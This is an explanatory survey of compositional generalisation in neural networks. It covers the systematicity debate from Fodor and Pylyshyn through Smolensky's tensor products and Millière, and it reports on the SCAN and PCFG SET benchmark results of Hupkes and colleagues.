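# Compositional Generalisation in Neural Networks and Robustness to Environmental Change

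## Compositional generalisation and the terms needed to discuss it

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", even if they have never heard that phrase. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and studies whether neural networks, the learning systems behind most current AI, can do the same. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued in 1988 that neural networks could not account for systematicity, the way some abilities are linked. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

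A speaker who has learned 20 adjectives and 50 nouns, 70 words in all, can understand 1,000 pairs by composing them. With 30 verbs as well, the speaker knows 100 words and can understand 30,000 sentences of the form "brown cats sleep". Because the number of combinations is the product of the number of words in each category, a learner who had to memorise each combination would soon run out of time.

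It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a learner has memorised sentences or can compose them. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with 10 names, 10 predicates and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for joining them, while another has learned each sentence as a separate fact. Both behave identically on those 100 sentences. To distinguish them, Evans proposes teaching both a new name in a single sentence, then testing that name with the other nine predicates. Only the first speaker understands the new sentences. Experiments on neural networks mostly follow the same plan, so the working definition of compositional generalisation is correct performance on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

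### The principle of compositionality

The standard explanation of this ability starts from a claim about language. According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of the way they combine. For two parts:

meaning(a combined with b) = f(meaning(a), meaning(b))

Here f is a function in the mathematical sense, so the same inputs always give the same output. Which f applies depends on how the parts are combined. For example, "house boat" and "boat house" contain the same words, but the first means a boat that serves as a house and the second means a shelter for boats.

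The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the general version of the principle as m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)). F is a rule of grammar that builds one expression out of k smaller ones, and m assigns meanings to expressions. Under the principle, every such F has a corresponding G that works on meanings alone. In "Caesar conquered Gaul", F joins "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul", while G takes the man Caesar and the set of people who conquered Gaul, and returns "true" if he is in the set. Because the output of one rule can serve as input to the next, a finite vocabulary and grammar can yield sentences of any length.

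### Why the principle is empty on its own

Taken alone, the principle of compositionality rules out almost nothing, because it does not specify what the parts are. A dictionary that lists whole sentences with their meanings satisfies the principle, since each sentence is a single part and there is nothing to combine. Such a dictionary is a memoriser, which the principle was supposed to exclude.

Hupkes and colleagues trace the point to a 1983 proof by Theo Janssen. Janssen showed that any assignment of meanings to any set of expressions a computer could list can be made compositional if one is free to choose the rules of grammar. Wlodek Zadrozny got a similar result in 1994 by changing the meanings instead. He gave each expression s a new meaning μ(s), which is a function, such that μ(s followed by t) = μ(s)(μ(t)). This makes the new system compositional even if the old one was not, and applying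 μ(s) to s returns the old meaning.

Fixing the parts in advance does not help much, since "is a function of" is such a weak relation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* has a scrambled version of French to illustrate this:

- "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks.
- "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances.
- "Le chat pue" means that the skunk eats.

The list is itself a function from words and structure to these meanings. The functional reading only rules out a difference in meaning between two sentences with the same structure and synonymous words, so a language without synonyms cannot violate it. But a person who had learned the first two sentences could not work out the third.

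Several philosophers have responded by requiring more than a function. Pelletier's *Semantic Compositionality* reports Peter Pagin's proposal that the function must be computable, perhaps even by any normal person. The linguist Kracht accepts that Janssen's proof is formally correct but replies that its notion of compositionality is not the one linguists have in mind. That seems right, but it implies that the intuitive notion needs a theory of parts and rules.

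We can't say whether a neural network is compositional until we specify which parts and which rules we mean. Hupkes and colleagues also argue that any network that copes with new sequences at all must have extracted some parts and some way to recombine them, so the interesting question is whether these match the parts and rules that we believe underlie the data.

A second gap is that the principle describes languages, while a network uses a language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a distinction from the philosopher Ryan Nefdt between process and outcome compositionality. Process compositionality means that the system actually computes the whole from its parts. Outcome compositionality requires only that its inputs and outputs look as if it did. A person who says "better late than never" may have built the phrase word by word or recalled it whole, and it sounds the same either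 way.

### Idioms and fake guns

Natural languages follow the principle only up to a point, even with sensible parts and rules. "Kick the bucket" can mean to die, but "kick the pail" cannot. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms. One defence of the principle is to treat each idiom as a single long word. This is a minor concession if speakers learn idioms one at a time, but some idioms are more flexible. "Pull strings" has the variant "pull legal strings", where the added adjective changes the meaning in a regular way, so the idiom's parts seem to contribute to its meaning. Petersen (2025), in *Degrees of Compositionality (In the Realm of Idioms)*, uses idioms to argue that the parts and structure of an expression determine its meaning to varying degrees.

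"Fake gun" raises a different problem. The simplest rule for an adjective and a noun is that both apply: a brown cat is brown and is a cat. Pelletier describes the more flexible rule that formal semanticists prefer, on which an adjective is a function that selects some of the things the noun covers. It can select differently for different nouns, so red hair need not be red in the way a red apple is. But a fake gun is not a gun, so neither rule works for it. The principle of compositionality still holds, because f may be any function, including one that leads from guns to things that merely look like guns. However, one rule will not serve for all adjectives. A learner who generalises from "brown" and "heavy" to "fake" will wrongly conclude that a fake gun is a gun.

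Context can also make the meaning of a phrase harder to predict from its words. At a children's party, "the dog spoon" may be the spoon with a picture of a dog on it or the one the dogs have licked. This is one reason much of the research uses small artificial languages, in which the experimenter has fixed the parts and the rules and knows the right answer to every new combination. However, success or failure in these languages may not carry over to English.

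### Training data, test data and held-out combinations

To test a network, researchers divide their examples into training data, which the network learns from, and test data, which they hold back until training is over. The meaning of a good test score depends on how they divide the examples.

A miniature language called SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, shows why. Its sentences are commands and their meanings are sequences of actions, so "jump twice and run" means JUMP JUMP RUN. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, describes several ways to divide the commands between training and testing. A random split assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test command such as "look around left twice and jump right twice" is new as a whole, but both halves appear in the training data, alone and joined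 to other commands, so the network can succeed by relying on the command's close resemblance to those it was trained on.

The alternative is to test on a held-out combination, one deliberately left out of the training data although each of its parts is present. In one such split, the experimenters removed every command that combines "around" with "right" from training. The network was still trained on "run right", "jump opposite right" and "look around left", and the test included "look around right". Recurrent networks of that period scored 100% on the random split and 2.5% on this one. These networks were small, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a random split can miss a failure to generalise to new combinations.

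Test combinations must be held out carefully, or failure is hard to interpret. In another split, the word "jump" appeared in training only as a bare command, and the test required combinations such as "jump twice". A learner might fail this test because it cannot generalise compositionally, or because it reasonably concluded from the training data that "jump" does not combine with other words. The "around right" split rules out the second explanation, because its training data show "left" and "right" behaving alike in every other context.

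Held-out combinations are a special case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. A random split involves no shift, since the training and test sets come from the same source. Holding out combinations changes only how the parts are arranged, but many real shifts are of other kinds. For example, Baroni notes that words with a few characters out of place could fool the networks of the time. A misspelling is not a new combination of familiar words, so a system that recombines words perfectly could still fail on misspelled ones.

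### Types of neural network

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Nobody writes parts or rules of grammar into the weights, so a network that has them has learned them from data.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one word at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Any information from the beginning of a sentence that the network uses later has to fit into that list. Modern versions have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state to keep.

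A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at each position in the sequence, so each unit in the first layer covers only a few neighbouring words. Units in later layers combine these local results and so cover more words.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. Its central mechanism, attention, compares a "query" vector at one position with a "key" vector at every position available to it, then averages the corresponding "value" vectors, giving more weight to better matches. Information can therefore pass directly between distant words, whereas a recurrent network must carry it through every word in between.

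A pretrained language model is a network, now usually a transformer, that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further for particular tasks, or users give it instructions, as with ChatGPT. The size of the text complicates the tests described above, because it is hard to be sure that a combination was absent from it.

### Compositional structure and modular structure

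A system has compositional structure if it is organised into reusable parts with rules for combining them. It has modular structure if it is organised into parts whose components interact much more with each other than with components of other parts. People often use "compositional" and "modular" interchangeably, but a system can have either kind of structure without the other.

The recurrent networks in the SCAN experiments had an encoder, which read the command, and a decoder, which produced the actions. Baroni calls this design modular because, in its basic version, the only link between the two is the encoder's final state. But the encoder and decoder always do the same two jobs in the same order, and no rule combines them in new ways. Despite being modular, these networks scored 2.5% on "around right".

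For the opposite case, take an early method of representing phrases that Hupkes and colleagues mention. Each word is a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector for a phrase is the sum of its words' vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "blue" is (2, 1), "sky" is (1, 3) and "car" is (0, 2). Then "blue sky" is (3, 4) and "blue car" is (2, 3). The word vectors are reusable parts and addition is the rule, so the scheme is compositional. It has no modules, though: both words contribute to both numbers, and no portion of the result belongs to "blue". (It is also a poor scheme, since addition ignores order and gives "house boat" and "boat house" the same vector. A later method makes the adjective a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector, which gives the two words different roles.)

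The distinction matters because evidence about modules is easily mistaken for evidence about composition. Baroni ended his 2019 review by asking whether more compositional networks, built for example from more structured modules, would also be more adaptive and more robust. This raises two questions. The first is whether neural networks generalise compositionally, both in their behaviour and in their internal representations. The second is whether a system needs compositional structure to stay competent as its environment changes, or whether such structure is only one of several things that can help.

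## Systematicity and the argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn against neural networks

The best-known argument that neural networks lack compositional structure is really an argument about the human mind. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed networks of simple units as models of how people think. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied in 1988 that the mind cannot be such a network, because thought is systematic. They defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer. Their argument has four premises:

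1. Thought is systematic: the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that mental representations have constituents (parts that have meanings of their own) and that mental processes are sensitive to how these are arranged.
4. A neural network either lacks such representations and processes, or has them and merely implements a Classical system.

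McLaughlin (2009) states the resulting dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic system, it is not an alternative to the Classical view.

### Evidence that thought is systematic

Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with language. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because he can learn any entry without the others. No native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. The claim is about grammar, not vocabulary, since people do learn words more or less one at a time.

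They extend the argument from language to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. Anyone who understands both sentences about John and the girl can therefore think both thoughts. They make the same claim about animals without language. If animal minds were unsystematic, some animals could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that this is an empirical question and bet that such animals are rare.

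Reasoning shows the same pattern. A person who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it from a sentence that lists three people, or four. No one can do this with two names and with four but not with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with gaps like these "punctate"; an example would be a mind that could think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

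An older argument for mental symbols started from productivity, the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any met before. The argument assumes that people could understand infinitely many sentences if they had unlimited time and memory. Connectionists rejected that idealisation. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two of the movement's leaders, pointed out that people struggle with nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it needs only sentences of three or four words.

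### Constituents and operations sensitive to structure

Two toy machines illustrate the Classical explanation. Both infer A from "A and B".

The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains "A", so the machine only has to copy part of what is already there. The same rule handles "C and D", and it works even if P is a long expression.

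The connectionist machine has one node for "A and B" and another for A, connected so that activity in the first excites the second. The node for "A and B" has no meaningful parts, although its label does, because the label is only there for the reader and doesn't affect how the machine runs. To infer C from "C and D", the machine needs more nodes and another connection, which it could lack even if it can infer A from "A and B".

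Constituents explain systematicity in the same way. If the thought that John loves the girl is built from representations of John, loving and the girl, then a mind that can have this thought already has all the parts of the thought that the girl loves John. The explanation also requires each part to mean roughly the same thing in both thoughts. Idioms don't meet this condition, and they are also unsystematic. For example, knowing what "kicked the bucket" means doesn't help someone understand "kicked over the bucket".

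Connectionists could decide to build only networks that have a node for "b loves a" whenever they have one for "a loves b". Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that this is possible but object that it stipulates systematicity without explaining it, because a theory has to name a mechanism that makes minds systematic.

### The choice between unstructured features and implemented symbols

Some connectionists hoped to get the effect of constituents from sets of features. On this approach, the thought that John loves Mary is the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that this breaks down when a thought has two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes

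{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" becomes exactly the same set. A finer feature, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the two. But then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences, and by one estimate they cite, there are about as many twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Giving the features parts and rules of combination would avoid this explosion, at the price of adopting the Classical view.

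Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a neural network can run a symbolic system, since a general-purpose computer can be built out of network units. But in that case, they argue, connectionism is a theory of the hardware. An ordinary computer also consists of elements that pass excitation to one another, and nobody infers from this that its programs work by spreading excitation.

This leaves connectionists four options. They can keep unstructured representations and give up explaining systematicity, or accept structured representations while insisting that mental processes are merely associative. They can also present networks as a theory of implementation, or claim that networks account for only some mental processes, such as statistical inference.

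### Behavioural and representational systematicity

The argument is about what happens inside a system, but most tests of neural networks measure only their outputs. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Behavioural systematicity is systematicity in a system's outputs, such as responding correctly to both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Representational systematicity comes from internal representations built from reusable constituents.

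An example from animal psychology shows that behaviour can be misleading evidence about representations. To test whether animals grasp the relation "same", researchers showed them a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and had them choose whether two blue shapes or a red shape and a blue one matched it. Mike Young and colleagues found that some animals solved the task by detecting how much variety each set contained, without reasoning about relations. A test can also miss an ability, as when a distracted child fails at something the child can do. Similarly, one component of a network might have systematic representations while a later component spoils the output. Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to back up behavioural tests by examining the representations directly.

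Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that the original debate was about how to explain systematicity, not whether networks can behave systematically. They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb), where aRb means that a stands in some relation R to b. As in Evans's thought experiment, a mind that had memorised all four would behave perfectly. But memorisation does not explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences, when some might have had three. An analysis into two names, a relation and a rule for combining them does explain it. On this reading, the challenge is to explain why there are no punctate minds, and a perfect test score does not explain this. Their immediate target is Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 claim to have met the challenge with a specially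 trained network.

This is a fair reading of the 1988 paper, which already allowed that networks could implement symbols and so behave systematically. But it also limits what the argument implies for engineering. Someone who wants a network to handle new combinations does not need a theory of why all human minds can do so, only a reason to expect the network to succeed on untested combinations. Representational systematicity would be one such reason.

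### Hadley's three levels

In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of behavioural systematicity according to how far a test sentence departs from the training data. The example sentences for the weak level below come from Vegner and colleagues, and the others are invented to fit Hadley's definitions.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | Only the combination. "Mary" has already been a subject and "John" an object. |
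| Quasi- | The same three, and: Jim says that John loves Mary. | Jim says that Mary loves John. | "Mary" has been a subject, and "John" an object, only in simple sentences and never in an embedded clause. |
| Strong | John loves Mary. Jim loves Mary. John loves Jim. | Mary loves Jim. | "Mary" has never been a subject anywhere. |

Full strong systematicity also covers embedded clauses, so a learner trained on the last set of sentences and some examples of embedding should handle "John says that Mary loves Jim". Hadley considered this level the closest to human ability.

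A learner could reach the weak level by keeping a separate list of words for each position in the sentence. It would then treat the subject "Mary" and the object "Mary" as unrelated words, and features such as John-agent and John-patient have the same problem. A learner with separate lists would fail the strong test, so passing that test is much better evidence that a learner has a single, reusable representation of Mary.

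Early networks often had this problem. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, reports that standard feedforward networks (in which information flows only from input to output) and recurrent networks cannot support strong systematicity if each word has its own input and output unit. This is because, if the output unit for "Mary" as subject is never active in training, the network only learns to keep it off, regardless of what it learns about the unit for "John".

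The levels also help to interpret the SCAN experiments. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity. The split in which "jump" appears in training only as a bare command is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. But they also cite Bastings and colleagues, who argue that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN without structured representations.

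### Smolensky's tensor products

The connectionist Paul Smolensky tried to give networks structured representations without turning them into conventional symbol systems. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, divides a structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the agent role and Mary fills the patient role. Every filler and every role is a vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one takes their tensor product f ⊗ r, which is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

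s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

As a small example, let John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences below, so we leave it out of the calculation. Each inner bracket is one row of a matrix.

"John loves Mary":

- John ⊗ agent = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- Mary ⊗ patient = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]
- Sum = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

"Mary loves John":

- Mary ⊗ agent = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]
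- John ⊗ patient = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]
- Sum = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The two sentences have different matrices although they contain the same words. Adding the word vectors instead would give (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for both and lose the information about who loves whom.

To find out who the agent is, multiply the matrix by the agent vector:

- [[1, 0], [0, 1]] × (1, 0) = (1, 0), which is John
- [[0, 1], [1, 0]] × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is Mary

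This works because multiplying a binding f ⊗ r by a vector q gives f times the dot product r · q. When q is the agent vector, the dot product is 1 for the agent role and 0 for the patient role, so only the agent's filler remains.

In this example each entry of the matrix stands for one word in one role, which is no better than having a dedicated unit for every such pair. The matrix is more useful when fillers and roles are patterns spread over many units, because similar words and similar roles can then have similar representations, and the network can generalise across both.

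The role vectors here are at right angles, but they only need to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If patient is (0.6, 0.8) instead, "John loves Mary" becomes [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is John with some Mary mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) recovers John exactly, because the dot product of this vector with agent is 1 and with patient is 0. If a structure has more roles than there are role units, such vectors cannot exist for every role, and the fillers start to interfere with each other. Smolensky counts this gradual decline as a merit. A fixed set of slots, by contrast, works perfectly until the slots run out, and then it cannot store any more fillers.

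Exact recovery also requires that each role has only one filler. If John and Bill are both agents, multiplying by the agent vector returns the sum of John and Bill, which does not show who is the agent of which clause. But roles can themselves have structure. Smolensky represents the vowel in "week" by binding it to a role built from the neighbouring sounds, i ⊗ (w ⊗ k). In the same way, John could fill the role agent ⊗ first clause while Bill fills agent ⊗ second clause. The scheme can therefore distinguish thoughts that would be identical if represented as a plain set of features.

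### Fodor and McLaughlin's reply

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. They accepted that tensor products encode structure but denied that this gives a network constituents in the Classical sense. When "A and B" is on the Classical machine's tape, "A" is there too and can cause what happens next. In a tensor product network, the units hold only the final matrix, and the separate vectors for John and for the agent role need not be active anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that these vectors cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought is systematic. They also argued that showing a systematic network is possible is not enough, because nothing about networks makes systematicity necessary.

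The point about causes seems the weaker of the two. The matrix for "John loves Mary" differs from the matrix for "Bill loves Mary" only because of who the agent is. A real network can multiply the matrix by the agent vector, and the result depends on that difference, so a process can be sensitive to the agent without a separate copy of John's vector. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, also uses Smolensky's model to argue that connectionists can account for representational systematicity without implementing a Classical system. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that many connectionists were already building structured representations, so structure could not be what divided them from their critics.

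These replies did not settle the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the models proposed up to then met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that the 1988 argument fails, but that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute its conclusion.

The complaint about necessity is stronger. A network that computes tensor products, and has vectors for John, Mary and the two roles, can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But a network need not compute tensor products, and one that does not may well be unsystematic. Being a neural network therefore does not guarantee that a system is systematic.

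### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that being a symbolic system does not guarantee systematicity either. A system can have constituents and operations sensitive to structure, and still have a grammar that excludes some combinations of those constituents.

In an example from Goodale and Mascarenhas, I(a, b, c) means that Ann introduced Bill to Claire. If the grammar allows any of the three names in any position, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences. If it allows only a in the first position and only b or c in the other two, there are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 sentences. A system with this restricted grammar is still fully symbolic, but it can represent Ann introducing Bill to Claire and not Bill introducing Ann to Claire.

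Some argue that symbolic systems are systematic by default. A grammar restricted to allow "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" is more complex than an unrestricted one, and anyone who proposed it would have to justify the extra complexity. Fodor and Pylyshyn had similarly written that a Classical (symbolic) theory would "have to go out of its way" to explain such gaps. Steven Phillips and William Wilson wanted a stronger guarantee than a default, and used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to identify the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

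The appeal to defaults is reasonable, but it changes the claim from what symbols guarantee to what they make easy, and that depends on how a system comes about. A general rule is easier for a person writing a grammar because it is shorter. For a network, the easy solution is whichever one training tends to find, which depends on the network's design and the data. A list works as well as a rule for four sentences, but a learner with a large vocabulary has much more reason to use a rule. An argument about networks in general therefore cannot show which solution a particular network will learn.

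### Doubts about how systematic people are

McLaughlin reports that some critics reject the premise that thought is systematic, and that others claim not to understand it. He defends the premise against both responses.

Language has exceptions. "John and Mary went to the store" implies that John went to the store, but "John and Mary are friends" does not imply "John are friends", and a red, white and blue flag is not a blue flag. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention these cases themselves and conclude that either people do not think in English, or the link between grammar and meaning is subtler in the language of thought than in formal logic. They also concede that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are.

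Experiments are more informative here than intuitions about sentences. Phillips and Halford cite psychological data that strongly support the claim that people generalise based on structure alone. In their simulations, feedforward and simple recurrent networks did not generalise as far as the human subjects, whereas tensor networks did. These findings support both the premise about people and Smolensky's remedy, but the comparison predates transformers and does not cover them.

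Even when people respond unsystematically, the cause may have nothing to do with how they represent sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that someone who has had an unpleasant experience with a man named Bill might react differently to sentences about Bill. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that the current debate depends partly on whether the aim is to model the perfect competence of an idealised symbolic system or the less consistent performance of actual people. If people are only approximately systematic, the Classical theory has to explain the lapses, and the connectionist theory has to explain why there are so few.

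### Millière's case that the dilemma is false

The dilemma also assumes that there is nothing between unstructured association and an implemented symbol system. The philosopher Raphaël Millière disputes this in the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University. He argues that modern networks generalise compositionally by computing over representations that have constituent structure, without implementing a Classical system. Classical systems join discrete symbols, whereas transformers, according to Millière, use attention to combine vectors through a "fuzzy" form of variable binding.

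Binding a variable means giving it a value, as when John becomes the value of "agent". In a conventional program, the value is either John or Mary. Attention averages vectors, so it can produce a mixture of the two. If a transformer gave a weight of 0.9 to John and 0.1 to Mary, the result with the vectors used earlier would be (0.9, 0.1). Later steps could usually treat this as John but occasionally go wrong.

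Whether this escapes the dilemma depends on what counts as implementation. When a computer runs a program, the program describes the computation exactly, and the electronics only explain how the machine carries it out. Smolensky thought that symbolic descriptions of the mind were approximate, and that only laws at the level of vectors could be exact. If he was right, a network's mistakes should depend on how similar its vectors are, as when the overlapping role vectors mixed some of Mary into John. A purely symbolic description gives no reason to expect this pattern.

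Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute the mixing to the physical medium, since they regard all behaviour as the joint product of symbol manipulation and the medium in which it takes place. But this answer becomes less convincing as the vectors explain more of the behaviour. If we need the vectors to predict most of what a system gets right and wrong, there is little point in calling the system an implementation of symbols.

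The survey by Millière and Buckner is more cautious than the talk. They describe evidence that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with some compositional structure, but leave open whether these amount to a Classical architecture. Goodale and Mascarenhas could add that a transformer that can learn such computations might also fail to. That is true, but Fodor and Pylyshyn asked in 1988 for a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and did not say it had to be part of the architecture. If training reliably produced systematic representations in networks that started without them, training would be a good candidate for that mechanism.

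## The five tests of Hupkes and colleagues

By 2019, researchers had published many tests of compositionality in neural networks and still disagreed about whether networks had it. Some had tested whether networks could apply rules to longer inputs, some whether they could process nested structure, and others whether they could divide an input into reusable parts. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the disagreement was less about the results than about what "compositional" means when applied to a network. They did not propose a new definition. They collected five properties that linguists and philosophers connect with compositionality, and designed a separate test for each:

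- Systematicity: does the network handle known parts in combinations it never met in training?
- Productivity: does it handle inputs longer than any it met in training?
- Substitutivity: does its output stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- Localism: does it work out the meaning of each part separately before combining them?
- Overgeneralisation: during training, does it apply a general rule even to exceptions?

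Systematicity and productivity are abilities of a language user. Substitutivity and localism are properties of the language itself, which a user may or may not respect, and overgeneralisation is a feature of how someone learns. A network could therefore have some of these properties and lack others, and a single score would not show which.

Hupkes and colleagues meant the tests to describe networks, not to prescribe what they should do. A perfect score on all five is not necessarily desirable. For instance, someone learning English should at first apply the regular past-tense rule and say "breaked", but eventually switch to "broke".

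### The artificial task PCFG SET

A network might do badly on English for reasons unrelated to composition, or do well by using memory and shortcuts. Hupkes and colleagues therefore built an artificial task, PCFG SET, in which composition is all there is to learn. (PCFG stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building expressions in which each rule has a probability.) The input is an instruction for editing strings of symbols, and the correct output is the string that results. There are ten functions:

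| Function | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | copy A B C | A B C |
| reverse | reverse A B C | C B A |
| shift | shift A B C | B C A |
| swap | swap A B C D | D B C A |
| repeat | repeat A B | A B A B |
| echo | echo A B C | A B C C |
| append | append A B , C | A B C |
| prepend | prepend A B , C | C A B |
| remove_first | remove_first A B , C | C |
| remove_second | remove_second A B , C | A B |

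The last four take two strings, with a comma between them. Either string can itself be the result of another function, so instructions can be nested to any depth. Take "append swap F G H , repeat I J":

1. "swap F G H" exchanges the first and last symbols and gives H G F.
2. "repeat I J" gives I J I J.
3. "append" joins the two results and gives H G F I J I J.

The data set has about 100,000 different examples, of which 85% are for training, 5% for validation (choosing the best version of a network during training) and 10% for testing. There are 520 symbols, and the strings in the instructions are at most five symbols long. No string occurs twice, so memorising them does not help. Hupkes and colleagues also adjusted the grammar's probabilities until the lengths and nesting depths of the instructions matched those of English sentences in a large translation corpus.

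### The networks and their scores

Hupkes and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer. They trained each one only on PCFG SET, for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) or until it stopped improving. They repeated every experiment three times and averaged the results.

They scored the networks in two ways. Accuracy is the proportion of outputs that match the correct string exactly. Consistency is how often a network gives identical outputs for two inputs that should give the same result, whether or not those outputs are correct. It can be used to test, for example, whether a network treats two words as synonyms even if it often gets both wrong.

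| Test | Measure | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, synonyms equally common | Consistency | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, synonym only in minimal contexts | Consistency | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
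| Localism | Consistency | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation, at its peak | Accuracy against the rule | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

On the ordinary test data, all three networks were perfect on instructions with a single function and became less accurate as instructions grew longer and more nested. "Reverse" was hard for the recurrent and convolutional networks but no harder than "swap" for the transformer. Hupkes and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's ability to relate any position to any other, while the other two networks have to encode the local order of the symbols.

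### Systematicity: pairs of functions kept out of training

For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed from training every instruction that contained any of four pairs of adjacent functions: "swap repeat", "append remove_second", "repeat remove_second" and "append swap". Every test instruction contained at least one of these pairs. The worked example above would be in the test data because it contains "append swap". A training instruction could still include both functions of a pair if another function separated them.

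All three networks did much worse on these held-out combinations than on the ordinary test data. The transformer's score fell from 0.92 to 0.72, ranging from 0.53 on "swap repeat" to 0.80 on the two pairs that include "remove_second". The drop is surprising because the ordinary test instructions are also new and also require recombining functions and strings.

Hupkes and colleagues suggest two explanations. Removing the pairs left slightly fewer examples of the functions in them, so the networks may have learned those functions less well. Or the networks may have learned common pairs as single units. Given "repeat copy swap echo X", such a network would apply two double functions instead of four single ones. This works on ordinary test data, where every pair also appeared in training, but fails on new pairs. Such a network does compose, but from larger parts than the experimenters intended.

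The test is also fairly easy by Hadley's standards. Vegner and colleagues judge that it appears to require only weak systematicity, since each function probably occurred in training in most of the positions it takes in the test. The networks' low scores are therefore not due to an unusually demanding test.

### Productivity: longer instructions

In the productivity test, the training instructions had up to 8 functions, and the test instructions had 9 to 35, with an average of 11.5. Accuracy was only 0.30 for the recurrent network, 0.31 for the convolutional network and 0.50 for the transformer.

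Part of this drop would occur even in a network that handled new lengths as well as familiar ones, because a longer instruction offers more chances to make a mistake. For example, a network that applied each function correctly 95% of the time would get 66% of eight-function instructions right and 54% of twelve-function ones. Hupkes and colleagues therefore compared these networks with the ones they had trained on ordinary data, which included long instructions. The transformer did worse on instructions with the same number of functions when its training data had no long instructions. The recurrent and convolutional networks had very similar scores with either training set, so much of their failure comes from the difficulty of applying many functions rather than from the new length.

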